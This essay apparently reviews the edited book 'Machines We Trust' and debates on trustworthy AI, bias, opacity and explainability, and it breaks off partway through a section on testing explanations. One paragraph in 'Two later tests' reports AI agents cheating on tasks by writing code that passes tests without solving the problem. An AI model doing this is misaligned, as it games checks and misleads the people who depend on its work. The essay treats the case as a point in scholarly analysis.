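# "Machines We Trust: Perspectives on Dependable AI", edited by Marcello Pelillo and Teresa Scantamburlo

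## What is the book, and what do its editors mean by trust in AI?

*Machines We Trust: Perspectives on Dependable AI* is a collection of nine chapters on what would make artificial intelligence (AI) worthy of people's trust. The editors are Marcello Pelillo, professor of computer science at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, and Teresa Scantamburlo, then a postdoctoral researcher at the university's European Centre for Living Technology. MIT Press published the 174-page book on August 24, 2021. In the review *One, none, one hundred thousand AIs*, Politi (2022) recommends it to advanced readers in AI, the ethics of technology and science policy.

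The contributors come from computer science, engineering, law and philosophy, and most of them write about machine learning. Pelillo's lectures explain that term with a cat. A programmer working in the traditional way writes out the test for a cat (two eyes, four legs, one tail), while a learning algorithm works out a test of its own from pictures that people have already labeled. The rule that comes out is a machine learning model. After the editors' introduction, the chapters fall into three parts:

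- "Setting the Stage": Nello Cristianini (chapter 2) describes the "ethical debts" that AI ran up through technical shortcuts, meaning the future cost of reworking systems whose design created ethical problems. Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong (chapter 3) examine the idea of trustworthy AI.
- "Issues": Mireille Hildebrandt (chapter 4) sorts the kinds of bias in machine learning. Katherine Strandburg (chapter 5) writes on decisions that rest on inscrutable rules, Federico Cabitza (chapter 6) on the unintended consequences of software that advises doctors, and Francesco Amigoni and Viola Schiaffonati (chapter 7) on prediction and the testing of robots.
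- "Prospects": Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach (chapter 8) ask what different people need to understand about a machine learning system. Robert Williamson (chapter 9) considers how AI may influence moral reasoning itself.

A draft of *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, by Vaughan and Wallach, gives the book's tentative title as *Machines We Trust: Getting Along with Artificial Intelligence*. The published subtitle is *Perspectives on Dependable AI*, and Politi takes "dependable" to cover both trustworthiness and reliability.

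### The editors' framing

According to the publisher's description of Pelillo and Scantamburlo's book, the central question is how engineers can build AI that people can trust, especially in law enforcement and hiring. The description ends hopefully, with humans and machines sharing a "hybrid society" in which AI can become an ally. It also mentions an "AI-decentered humanity", which is Cabitza's proposal, not the editors'.

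None of this defines trust, but the editors' earlier teaching gives a better idea of what they had in mind. In September 2016 they taught a tutorial, *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2016), in which Pelillo covered the theory of knowledge and Scantamburlo covered ethics (privacy, fairness and accountability). Three months later their research center in Venice hosted a one-day workshop, the IEEE SMC Society's *The Human Use of Machine Learning* (2016). Four of its eight invited speakers, Hildebrandt, Schiaffonati, Simon and Strandburg, later wrote for the book.

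Pelillo's own interest starts from induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. His lecture *Through the Philosopher's Glass* (Pelillo, 2017) called machine learning "the continuation of epistemology by other means" (epistemology is the theory of knowledge). The lecture goes back to David Hume's point that even if bread nourished someone yesterday, logic does not guarantee that it will nourish anyone tomorrow. The same problem applies to a machine learning model, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, and they disagree about the next case.

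Statistics offers a partial answer, which Pelillo set out in the 2016 tutorial. Let R(f) be the true error rate of a rule f, and R_emp(f) its error rate on the n examples from which the computer learned. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √[ (h(log(2n/h) + 1) − log(δ/4)) / n ]

Here h, the "VC dimension", measures how flexible the family of candidate rules is. It is the largest number of points that the family can separate in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, h is 3. With 95% confidence, the true error rate then exceeds the observed one by at most about 16 percentage points with 1,000 examples, and by at most about 2 with 100,000. This is a precise form of reliability, but it holds only if every example, past and future, is an independent draw from the same distribution. So a hiring model that learned from one decade's applicants has no such guarantee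 for the next decade's.

The lectures then turn from error rates to society. Pelillo (2018), in *Opacity, Neutrality, Stupidity*, names three challenges for AI and opens with a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1950 Wiener wrote that people should not let a machine decide their conduct unless they had examined how it acts and knew that it would act on principles they accept. These are separate conditions, one about knowledge and one about values. Pelillo also used Wiener's warning to begin the discussion of society in the 2017 lecture, and it is the closest either lecture comes to a standard for trusting a machine.

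In Pelillo's title, "opacity" refers to the difficulty of finding out why a model gives the answer it does, and "neutrality" to the mistaken belief that technology is free of bias. Pelillo borrows "stupidity" from the economist Carlo Cipolla, for whom a stupid person harms others while gaining nothing, and is for that reason more dangerous than a bandit. The lecture's examples are image classifiers that score well on tests but fail when someone alters a picture slightly or wears specially patterned glasses. People can take precautions against a bandit by guessing what he wants, but they can't do this with a classifier because it has no motives.

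In both lectures, Pelillo points out that humans are biased too, and he does not conclude that people should distrust algorithms in general. He asks, "When should we trust humans and when algorithms?" and leaves the question open in the slides. The question compares trust in a person with trust in a program as if they were the same sort of thing, and many philosophers would object to that.

### Trust and reliability

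Philosophers distinguish trust from reliability, though the two words are nearly interchangeable in everyday English. Politi traces the distinction to Annette Baier (1986) and Richard Holton (1994). Reliability is consistent performance of a task. Trust also includes an expectation of good will or commitment, so a failure can count as betrayal. A carpenter relies on a hammer and may be annoyed if its head flies off, but it would make no sense to resent the hammer or demand its reasons. If a workmate had promised to fix the loose head and deliberately left it, resentment would be appropriate.

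*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) answers skeptics who argue that AI systems cannot be trustworthy. The skeptics hold that something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, good will or a sense of moral obligation, and that AI systems have none of these. On their view, neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to an AI system, just as no color applies to a number.

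The argument depends on its first premise. Someone who thinks of trust as a calculation of how likely a thing is to perform will reject that premise, and can then speak of trusting a machine. But this makes trust hard to distinguish from reliance, and the philosophers wanted to keep the two distinct.

Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, warns that calling a system trustworthy encourages people to assign responsibility to something that cannot bear it, which weakens the accountability of those who built and sold it. To Politi, however, "reliable" seems too narrow a word for AI. A hammer only has to work, but people also want an AI system to do its task fairly, without harm, and to some extent explainably.

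### The European guidelines and chapter 3

The phrase owes much of its popularity to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a 52-member body appointed by the European Commission. The group's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

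*Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI* (Rieder, Simon and Wong, 2021), the book's third chapter, is about these guidelines. Rieder, Simon and Wong place them in a period of growing public criticism, as AI spread into sensitive areas of life without proper checks. They report that some people saw the guidelines as an important step in governing AI, while others thought they drew effort away from real regulation.

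The harshest version of the second reaction came from inside the expert group. Freiman reports that two of its members, the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the few ethicists in the group had served as "a fig leaf". Metzinger called trustworthy AI a marketing narrative invented by industry, and dismissed the concept as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. Whether industry uses the concept for marketing is a separate question from whether it makes sense, and even a confused concept can lead to good law. Metzinger also conceded that the guidelines were the best platform available anywhere at the time for the next stage of the debate.

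Rieder, Simon and Wong take a middle position. According to Freiman, who gives the fullest account of their view, they accept that trust involves the motives of the one trusted, and so they reject the view that trust is mere calculation. But they still speak of trust in AI, because they count the people who design and run an AI system as part of it. On their view, trust in the system makes sense to the extent that it is also directed at those people.

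Freiman finds four difficulties in the chapter that stand in the way of trustworthy AI, some of them about knowledge and some moral. A program that ranks job applicants can illustrate them:

- The system has to be capable of what people expect of it. The program must actually pick out good candidates, reliably.
- Someone has to monitor its limits and the promises made for it. If it works poorly for applicants with unusual careers, employers need to hear so.
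- It has to take account of the interests and values of those who depend on it, the most vulnerable above all. Here that means the applicants, who did not choose the program, as well as the employer, who did.
- Its makers have to disclose how it works and what it is for, including who profits from it.

The editors argue that each difficulty can be overcome in principle, but they question the means. A standards body can test a system's accuracy and issue a certificate, but they do not believe that a certificate can settle whose interests the system should serve. They are skeptical of attempts to sell trustworthy AI as a "ready-made label or brand", and call for a "trustworthy AI culture" that involves the public and protects foundational values. They conclude that safe and reliable products are worth having, but that trust should go only to the democratic and political culture around them.

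This answers the skeptics well, because a political culture is made up of people who can keep or break commitments. But if only the surrounding culture deserves trust, then "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for "AI from trustworthy institutions", and Metzinger was right about the machines. A culture is also much harder to inspect than a product, so a hospital choosing between two diagnostic programs will get more help from a test report than from studying the culture that produced them.

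### Did the guidelines distract from regulation?

The revised manuscript of Pelillo and Scantamburlo's volume dates from July 2020, nine months before the European Commission proposed its Artificial Intelligence Act, so the chapter could not take the Act into account. Zanotti and colleagues describe the guidelines as having preceded and inspired that proposal, which the European Union made law in 2024. If the charge was that ethical principles would replace legislation, it was wrong, because in Europe the principles contributed to legislation.

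The charge that the guidelines delayed regulation is harder to dismiss. Freiman lists prolonging an ethical debate while companies build the technology as a known tactic of "ethics washing" (using the language of ethics to hold off regulation). "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and policing, to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earliest will bind companies more than eight years after the guidelines appeared, a long time to rely on voluntary principles. But lawmakers postponed duties they had already enacted, and that delay is not evidence that the guidelines caused the wait.

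### The phrase since the book

The conceptual dispute over trust in AI continues, though its terms are clearer. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in the survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as good will, commitment or responsibility. Nearly everyone agrees that people can rely on AI. The dispute is over whether anything in or around an AI system can provide the extra factor.

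Freiman summarizes the arguments of several critics who reject the phrase "trustworthy AI". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that trust holds only between peers, and that companies can record who did what to a piece of software, so there is always a human to hold to account. Mark Ryan reviews the main philosophical theories of trust and finds that AI meets the conditions only of a theory that describes reliance rather than trust. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

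Defenders of trust in AI disagree about what it is. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues drop the extra factor and say that a doctor trusts a medical AI system when willing to rely on it without further checking. Trust in this sense can be observed, but recommending that doctors stop checking is uncomfortable in a hospital. As Durán and Pozzi describe it, Philip Nickel proposes that people trust a system when they give it discretion to decide, while the designers answer for the moral expectations that come with it. Others credit AI with a minimal kind of agency. Durán and Pozzi find notable shortcomings in the current attempts to extend trust to AI, but also arguments worth pursuing.

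Zanotti and colleagues, who include the book's contributor Schiaffonati, offer probably the most workable defense of the word "trustworthy" for AI. They treat trust in AI and trust between people as two notions with a common core, and use "trustworthy" to describe the ethical choices that go into designing and using a system. A program can then be reliable without being trustworthy, for example if it accurately identifies faces for an unethical purpose. Calling a program trustworthy in this sense does not imply that it has good intentions. This defense does not answer Freiman's objection that members of the public who hear the word will not have read the definition.

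Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) take a position similar to Chapter 3's. Writing about the AI Act, they argue that trustworthiness belongs to a network in which people still play a fundamental role, and not to the artifact alone. Practitioners still use the phrase "trustworthy AI", but their concerns have shifted. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on an international workshop held that April, reports broad agreement on principles very close to the expert group's seven, but persistent difficulty in putting them into practice.

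## Where do bias and opacity in learning systems come from?

The expert group's principles may be hard to apply partly because the problems they address have a common origin. In *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, the book's second chapter, Cristianini (2019) argues that opacity, bias, loss of privacy and manipulation all follow from the choices that made AI successful. If he is right, engineers cannot fix these problems one at a time, as they would ordinary design flaws.

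### Three shortcuts

The founders of AI hoped to discover the principles behind vision or language and then build machines based on them, much as space engineers start from the laws of physics. After decades, this approach had not produced usable translation or vision systems. From the late 1990s, researchers in one area after another stopped looking for explicit rules and instead trained statistical programs on large amounts of data. Cristianini calls this a paradigm shift in Thomas Kuhn's sense, because researchers changed what they counted as success. A translation program no longer had to be based on a theory of language if its translations were good enough.

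Cristianini traces opacity mainly to the first shortcut, the use of correlations in place of causal models. In the 2000s, for example, translation programs consisted mostly of huge tables of stored phrases. This removed the need to understand language, but users had little chance of learning why a program gave a particular answer, since the reasons lie partly in the algorithm and partly in the data.

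Correlations can also mislead. Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, retells the case of a program that predicted which pneumonia patients were at low risk. It was accurate on its data, and it treated asthma, chest pain and recent heart problems as signs of low risk. Doctors saw at once that this was backwards. Hospitals routinely admit such patients, and the care they get there may be why they do better than others. If the program had been used to send them home, they would have lost that care.

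Statistical programs need a lot of data, and collecting it carefully, as drug companies do for clinical trials, is expensive. The second shortcut was to take data "from the wild", using records that already existed as a by-product of other activities. Cristianini quotes a 2009 article in which Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google advised researchers to use the data available instead of hoping for annotated data. For example, translations are plentiful because people translate documents every day, but nobody routinely labels the parts of speech in a sentence, so a program that learns to do this needs examples labelled by paid experts, who often disagree.

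Data from the wild also contain people's prejudices. A program that learns the meaning of "nurse" and "pilot" from the words around them will also pick up which job people associate with women. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan found gender and racial bias in word representations learned this way. Cristianini suggests such bias might help explain reports that job advertisements aimed at women offered lower pay than those aimed at men, but advertisers' own choices could produce the same gap.

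The demand for data gave companies a reason to record what people do online, and Cristianini connects this to the loss of privacy. One of his examples is Prism, the program that gave US intelligence agencies access to emails and search histories held by internet companies. Reading stored emails does not require machine learning, so Prism is weak evidence for his argument. His other examples are stronger. Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to infer people's personalities and target political advertisements, and insurers tried to set prices by personality in the same way.

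A learning program also needs some sign of whether it has succeeded. Asking users is a chore for them, so the third shortcut was to watch what they did and use it as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. In 1996 Justin Boyan, Dayne Freitag and Thorsten Joachims described a search engine that recorded which results people clicked. They reasoned that those results were probably relevant, because people saw a detailed abstract of each result before choosing.

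That was sensible for search. Recommendation uses the same techniques, but the user has not asked for anything, and the company may earn more by persuading people than by satisfying them. A click can reflect a weakness as easily as a preference, and the program cannot distinguish the two. Cristianini worries that designers may end up with a machine that specializes in finding and exploiting its users' weaknesses.

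This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a site shows each of two videos to 1,000 people. The first gets 120 clicks, and 30 of those viewers later judge it worthwhile. The second gets 60 clicks, and 48 of those viewers judge it worthwhile. A recommender that maximizes clicks will choose the first video. At these rates, another 100,000 showings would bring 12,000 clicks and 3,000 worthwhile viewings, while the second video would have brought 6,000 clicks and 4,800 worthwhile viewings.

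More data of the same kind would make the two click rates more precise but would not correct the mistake. The statistical guarantee in Pelillo's tutorial would not help either, because it would limit the program's error in predicting clicks, which are the wrong target. Asking viewers would reveal the problem, but if only one in twenty answered, those 180 viewings would produce nine answers, which is why designers prefer clicks.

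### Ethical debt

Cristianini calls the consequences of these choices "ethical debt", adapting the term "technical debt" from software engineering. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hasty code to a loan. A team can release its product sooner, but it will have to rework the code later, and changes get harder the longer it waits. Technical debt can be worth taking on. Ethical debt works the same way, except that the rework deals with ethical problems, such as harm to users.

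He also borrows the economists' notion of an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no control over its creation. The comparison with a loan is weakest here. A team that writes hasty code will usually suffer for it, but a company whose recommender maximizes clicks is not harmed when its users waste their evenings. It has little reason to repay the debt until a law, a court or public anger forces it to.

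Much of what Cristianini proposes is therefore regulation, one domain at a time:

- In place of correlations, lawmakers could require interpretable causal models wherever people are entitled to an explanation of an important decision. This might reduce accuracy, and society might have to hold back where nobody can build such a model. Cristianini thinks this unlikely to happen but worth discussing for selected sectors.
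- Developers who use data from the wild would have to know their "data supply chain", as people should know where their food comes from. A certificate might show that a collection of text is suitable for correcting spelling but not for learning the meaning of sensitive words. Preparing data as rigorously as clinical trials do would be very expensive, so he suggests closer regulation of data markets as a more realistic step.
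- In place of implicit signals, programs in some domains could learn only from what users deliberately tell them. Social networks could also separate a reaction meant for friends from one meant for the recommender. But many users resist giving feedback, and they often do not fully know what they need.

Cristianini concedes that without the shortcuts, AI would hardly work today and there would be no AI industry. Researchers would still be struggling to write rules for telling a cat from a dog. They would have had to pay for large datasets before knowing whether the data would be useful, and to rely on feedback that users do not like to give. He writes that taking on the debt may well have been the right decision.

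Cristianini also accepts that some services may have no socially acceptable equivalent. The word "debt" is too optimistic for these, because no amount of rework would remove the harm, and society must either tolerate it or give up the service. He later developed the argument in a book for general readers, *The Shortcut: Why Intelligent Machines Do Not Think Like Us* (2023).

### The bias that learning requires

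Cristianini treats bias as a harm that came from the data. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who contributed the chapter "The Issue of Bias: The Framing Powers of Machine Learning", uses the word more broadly. In *Sustainable Software*, a lecture that postdates the book, Hildebrandt (2023) distinguishes three kinds of bias: productive bias, without which a machine cannot learn; ethical bias, which may create or reinforce unfairness; and unlawful bias, which discriminates on a ground that the law prohibits.

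Productive bias is what the computer scientist Tom Mitchell calls inductive bias, the set of assumptions that lets a program generalize beyond its examples. An invented case shows why a program needs these assumptions. Suppose an employer describes applicants by three yes-or-no facts: whether they have a degree, experience and a recommendation. That makes 8 kinds of applicant and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for deciding whom to hire. If a program has seen the right decision for five of the eight kinds, 2³ = 8 rules still fit everything it has seen. For each of the other three kinds, four of those rules lead to an offer and four to a rejection, so a program with no preference among rules can only guess.

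Now suppose the program assumes that only one of the three facts matters. If all five applicants with a degree got an offer and those without one were rejected, only one rule fits the decisions, and it determines the remaining cases. The assumption may be false, but without some assumption the program cannot learn anything about new applicants. Hildebrandt argues in the 2019 article that training data must also be biased, because a program can find patterns only where the data are skewed in some direction. She compares this to the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's view that people need some prejudice to begin to understand a thing, and that what matters is their willingness to question that prejudice.

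### Unfair and unlawful bias

A pattern that helps a program predict can still lead to unfair treatment. Hildebrandt's example is COMPAS, software that scores people's risk of reoffending for US courts. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated Black people as high risk more often than white people. Correcting this is difficult because different notions of fairness may be incompatible, as she notes, citing the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova.

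Another example with invented numbers shows the conflict. Two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in the first and 20 in the second go on to reoffend. In both groups, the score catches 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it rates as high risk do reoffend, so it treats the groups alike by these two measures. But in the first group it rates 50 people as high risk and is wrong about 20 of them, which is 40% of those who did not reoffend. In the second group it rates 20 people as high risk and is wrong about 8, which is only 10% of those who did not reoffend. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the score wrongly flags some people, no adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups.

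Only some bias is unlawful. Hildebrandt (2021), in *Discrimination, Data-driven AI Systems and Practical Reason*, discusses an insurer that charges more for life insurance in a poor neighborhood because its residents die younger on average. Low income is not usually a prohibited ground of discrimination, so the higher price is generally lawful, even for a resident who will live to ninety. The higher price becomes indirect discrimination only if it disproportionately affects a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, someone can prove this, and the insurer cannot justify it.

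Deleting ethnicity from an insurer's data does not remove the bias, because neighborhood can act as a proxy for ethnicity. To check for this, an auditor needs to know people's ethnicity, which the law may forbid the insurer to collect. Hildebrandt expects deep learning to make proxies harder to detect, because it combines so many variables that it may be impossible to say which is a proxy for which.

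Removing all bias is therefore not a coherent aim. A program without inductive bias could not learn, and a change that makes a system fairer by one measure can make it less fair by another. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (2026) opens by telling lawyers that AI systems often depend on bias. A company accused of discrimination might then defend itself by replying that all machine learning is biased. The separate category of unlawful bias is a good answer to that defence, because the need for some bias does not justify a prohibited kind.

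### What a system can "perceive"

The "framing powers" in Hildebrandt's title are the effects of design choices on what a system can take in. LSTS, her research group in Brussels, writes that machine learning applications "frame whatever they 'perceive'". The choices begin before any calculation. Hildebrandt (2023) points out in *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning* that anyone counting the cups in a building must first decide whether a small espresso glass is a cup.

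Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architecture*, gives examples with higher stakes. A developer might train a diagnostic program on treatment records. But doctors document treatment with insurance codes and often choose a code that gets the patient's costs covered, so the program learns partly about billing. If a developer makes efficient navigation the goal of a self-driving car, the car may mistake a pedestrian for a plastic bag. In both cases the program might score well on its own test, because the test uses the same proxy.

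Cristianini and Hildebrandt agree that the problems start with design and that proxies are central to them. Both also distrust data collected for another purpose. Hildebrandt cites a "first law of informatics", which the medical informatics researcher J. van der Lei proposed in 1991: data should be used only for the purpose they were collected for, so using data from the wild breaks the law by definition.

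Cristianini and Hildebrandt differ over whether designers could avoid the problem. Cristianini describes how researchers took shortcuts and says they can now reconsider some of them, with explicit data and explicit feedback as the sounder alternative. Hildebrandt considers explicit data to be proxies too, because someone chose the labels, and even doctors disagree about diagnoses. She proposes "agonistic machine learning", which would require companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning to explore other ways of modeling the same person, so that people could contest the result. On her view, the need to question a model's assumptions never ends, even though shortcuts could in principle all be corrected. She seems right about this, although Cristianini better explains why so many systems went wrong in similar ways at about the same time.

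### Two later tests

Two developments since Cristianini's draft bear on the debt argument, though the connection is an interpretation, not his claim. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This fits the idea that data from the wild can look cheap and cost a great deal later, but Anthropic paid for past copying, whereas ethical debt is the cost of reworking a system. The claims also concerned pirated copies, so the settlement does not show what using data from the wild costs in general. In June 2025, two California judges had found that AI companies' use of books was fair, though one of them said that such copying will often be illegal.

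The other development is that AI agents sometimes cheat on the tasks people give them, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The test result is then a misaligned proxy for solving the problem, just as clicks can be a misaligned proxy for whether a video is worth watching. This supports Hildebrandt's side of the disagreement, because engineers write such tests on purpose, and an explicit goal can be as poor a proxy as a click.

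## Do explanations let people judge a machine's decisions?

Hildebrandt wants people to be able to contest how a system models them, which they can do only if they can find out what its decision is based on. In *Adjudicating with Inscrutable Decision Rules*, the book's fifth chapter, Strandburg (2021) considers what happens to judges and other officials when part of a decision comes from a rule that nobody can explain. Strandburg's 2019 companion essay, *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, covers the people who design such rules. It explains at length what purposes reasons serve, and cites the chapter's manuscript for its points about officials.

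### What reasons are for

Strandburg, a law professor at New York University, thinks the debate has focused too much on the person being judged. Decisions about bail, credit or child welfare usually come from a chain of people, who all need explanations for different purposes. A legislature or a company sets the goals, rulemakers turn the goals into criteria, and an adjudicator, such as a judge or a caseworker, applies the criteria to each case.

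People can respond to a decision about them when they know the reasons for it. A defendant, for example, can look for evidence against those reasons. Giving reasons also shows respect, because an authority that gives none treats people as objects to manage.

An adjudicator needs to know a rule's purpose to see when the rule does not fit. A judge can apply a legal limit on blood alcohol without knowing how the number was chosen, because above the limit there is nothing left to decide. But US sentencing guidelines are only advisory, and a judge cannot sensibly depart from a suggested sentence without understanding the basis for it. A risk score from a machine learning model is usually advisory too. If a defendant has just found steady work, the judge might want to lower the score, but if the model is inscrutable, the judge cannot tell whether the score already reflects the job.

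Rulemakers who have to explain their reasoning notice gaps in it and find it harder to hide a bias. Outsiders who read the explanation can then point out cases the rulemakers overlooked.

Defenders of automation often reply that human minds are black boxes too. Strandburg answers that this is exactly why the law requires reasons. Judges have to show that a decision is justified, but nobody expects them to report their thought processes accurately. Other people can check the justification without knowing what the judge was thinking.

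Makers of a machine learning tool can meet much of this demand. They can explain in ordinary language which part of a decision the tool automates, what outcome it predicts, which facts it uses, and how officials should combine its output with the other information they have. They can also document where the training data came from and how they tested the model. With these explanations, people without training in statistics can raise some serious objections. For example, they can point out that a tool predicts arrest for any crime, while a judge setting bail may want to know whether a defendant will commit a serious one.

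The model's makers cannot explain how it gets from the facts to the prediction. Readers of a written rule can imagine an unusual case and work out how the rule would apply, but they cannot do this with a model whose logic they cannot follow. Strandburg argues that this weakens both of the usual protections against bad rules, because rulemakers cannot look for blind spots in advance and adjudicators cannot tell when to make an exception.

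Strandburg does not want to ban such tools, because a ban might lead courts and agencies to decide that the duty to explain does not apply to software at all. She argues instead that agencies should publish everything they can explain about a tool and should not sign confidentiality agreements that prevent this. This is a sensible compromise for rulemakers, but it is less useful to a judge who has to decide whether one defendant is an exception.

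### Do human judges explain themselves any better?

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, challenges the argument that courts should keep human judges because only humans can explain their decisions. (Hercules is the ideal judge in Ronald Dworkin's philosophy of law.) Cox reads the argument as requiring an "aligned" explanation, in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that produced it. Cox argues that good human judges often, and rightly, don't give such explanations.

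In Cox's example, a self-driving car is about to hit a crowd. A bystander named Turner hacks into it and steers it away, knowing that it will hit a cyclist named Primo. Primo sues. The judge finds two theories of what judges should do equally likely to be correct. Under one, Primo must win because Turner used a person as a mere means, while under the other, Turner must win because saving the public is a complete defense. Under either theory, the opposite ruling is an obvious mistake.

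It would then be rational to flip a coin, but not to say so in the written opinion, because under both theories a coin toss is the wrong basis for the ruling. The judge therefore publishes the reasons for the winning side, which did not settle the case. Cox argues that the problem does not depend on an exact tie. A judge who leans one way and weighs the harm of being wrong would usually have the same reason to leave this out of the opinion.

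This weakens Strandburg's argument less than it weakens others, because Strandburg never asked for aligned explanations. But if a sound justification is enough, a language model that writes a sound legal opinion might seem to meet the standard, even when the text has nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict. Cox says that anyone who objects to this needs to explain better why the mismatch matters for machines and not for people.

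Precedent may distinguish a court's reasons from a model's. A court's published reasons constrain later cases, even if a coin toss decided the first. A justification that a model writes after a decision does not by itself constrain the model's next decision, so a lawyer cannot rely on it for advice. This difference comes from how courts use opinions, not from anything special about human minds, and a legal system could in principle hold a machine to its earlier opinions too.

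Cox also criticizes the advocates of machine judges, who say that people have a right only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox objects that someone has to tell the machine what "better" means. If the designers are unsure but build in one answer, the machine will apply it to every future case, whereas a human judge could reconsider the question each time.

### The pneumonia model

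Vaughan and Wallach, who are computer scientists, ask a more practical question in the book's eighth chapter: what does a particular person need to understand, and does a given explanation provide it? Following the European expert group, they divide transparency into three parts:

- Traceability means that developers document their goals, definitions, design choices and assumptions.
- Communication means that they are open about where they use machine learning and what its limits are.
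- Intelligibility means that people can understand and monitor a system as far as their own goals require.

Most of what Strandburg wants agencies to publish comes under traceability and communication. Intelligibility is harder to achieve because it depends on who is asking.

The chapter's main example is the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. It came from a 1990s project that compared several kinds of model, including a simple one made of readable rules. According to one rule, asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. This puzzled the researchers until they realized that hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where most did well.

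Ordinary testing would miss this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hospital gives intensive care to all its pneumonia patients who have asthma, and 50 of every 1,000 die, compared with 100 of every 1,000 other pneumonia patients. A model will correctly learn from these records that the patients with asthma die half as often. But the hospital needs to know how many of them would die if it sent them home, which might be 200 of every 1,000. The model would still pass a test on other records from the same hospital, because the asthma patients in those records also had intensive care.

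Spotting the problem took someone who knew some medicine and read the rule. Strandburg points out that the team could have foreseen it from the data alone, but did not. A neural network in the same project predicted more accurately and presumably had the same fault, but nobody could have found it by inspecting the network. The network might also have learned other dangerous patterns that the simpler model had not.

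This is strong evidence that explanations can help, but whether they do depends on what the reader already knows. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they knew that asthma is dangerous. If the rule had been about a blood marker they knew little about, they could have read it without noticing anything strange.

### Simple models and explanations after the fact

One way to make a model intelligible is to keep it simple. Some models are point systems that a decision-maker can memorize. Generalized additive models (GAMs) are more flexible. They add up a separate contribution from each fact:

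score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Here b is a constant, and each f can be a curve of any shape. An engineer can plot the curves one at a time, so it would be easy to see if asthma's contribution lowered the risk.

The other way is to build a complex model and explain its predictions afterwards. Suppose a model refuses someone a loan. Three common techniques would explain the refusal differently:

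- LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple straight-line formula to the model's behavior for very similar applicants. It might report that, near this applicant, each extra $1,000 of income adds two points to the score.
- SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the credit or blame among the facts, using a method from game theory. Say the average score is 50 and this applicant gets 20. Taking account of income alone would lower the score to 40, and debt alone would lower it to 44. If income comes first, it accounts for 10 points of the drop and debt for 20. If debt comes first, it accounts for 6 and income for 24. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so income gets 17 points of the blame and debt gets 13, which add up to the full drop of 30.
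- A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as owing $3,000 less.

These techniques usually explain one prediction, not the whole model, and Vaughan and Wallach warn that the explanation may not reflect what the model does. Some techniques give quite different explanations for two nearly identical applicants. Vaughan and Wallach compare the techniques' explanations to after-the-fact justifications. Cox finds the same gap between stated and actual reasons in judges. The gap is hard to close completely because an explanation that matched a complicated model in every detail would be just as complicated.

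Simple models avoid this problem. Vaughan and Wallach cite evidence that on many tasks, including some in medicine and criminal justice, simple models do nearly as well as complex ones, although many people assume they are less accurate. Engineers therefore have good reason to use a simple model for important decisions when they can. Strandburg is less optimistic, noting that developers often choose inscrutable models because they fit the training data more closely, though this does not guarantee better predictions about new cases.

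### Different people, different explanations

No technique suits everyone. The rejected loan applicant may want a counterfactual, because it suggests something to do. It is less useful to an engineer looking for a fault in the model, who needs to know about more than one applicant. Vaughan and Wallach also describe a system that rated teachers using only their students' test scores. Its rating of one teacher changed dramatically within a year. An explanation showing that the system used only test scores would have given the school good reason to trust it less, although makers of AI often offer explanations to increase trust.

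Sometimes the data needs explaining rather than the model. Vaughan and Wallach helped develop "datasheets", documents that record why and how someone collected a dataset, what is in it, and what it is suitable for. A developer can read one before training any model, when problems with the data are easier to fix. This approach is close to Cristianini's idea of a data supply chain.

Error rates need explaining too, because an average can hide a group for whom the system works badly. Researchers who examined the mistakes of a commercial program that classified faces by gender found especially high error rates for women with short hair who wore no make-up and were not smiling. People also use accuracy figures to decide how far to trust a model. In experiments that Vaughan and Wallach ran with a colleague, both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants saw for themselves affected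 their trust.

### Testing explanations on people

Vaughan and Wallach insist that researchers test explanations on the people who will use them, since intuitions about what is clear can be wrong. They had learned this from experiments they ran with Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and others, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). The team registered its plans in advance and asked a total of 3,800 people, recruited online, to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model.

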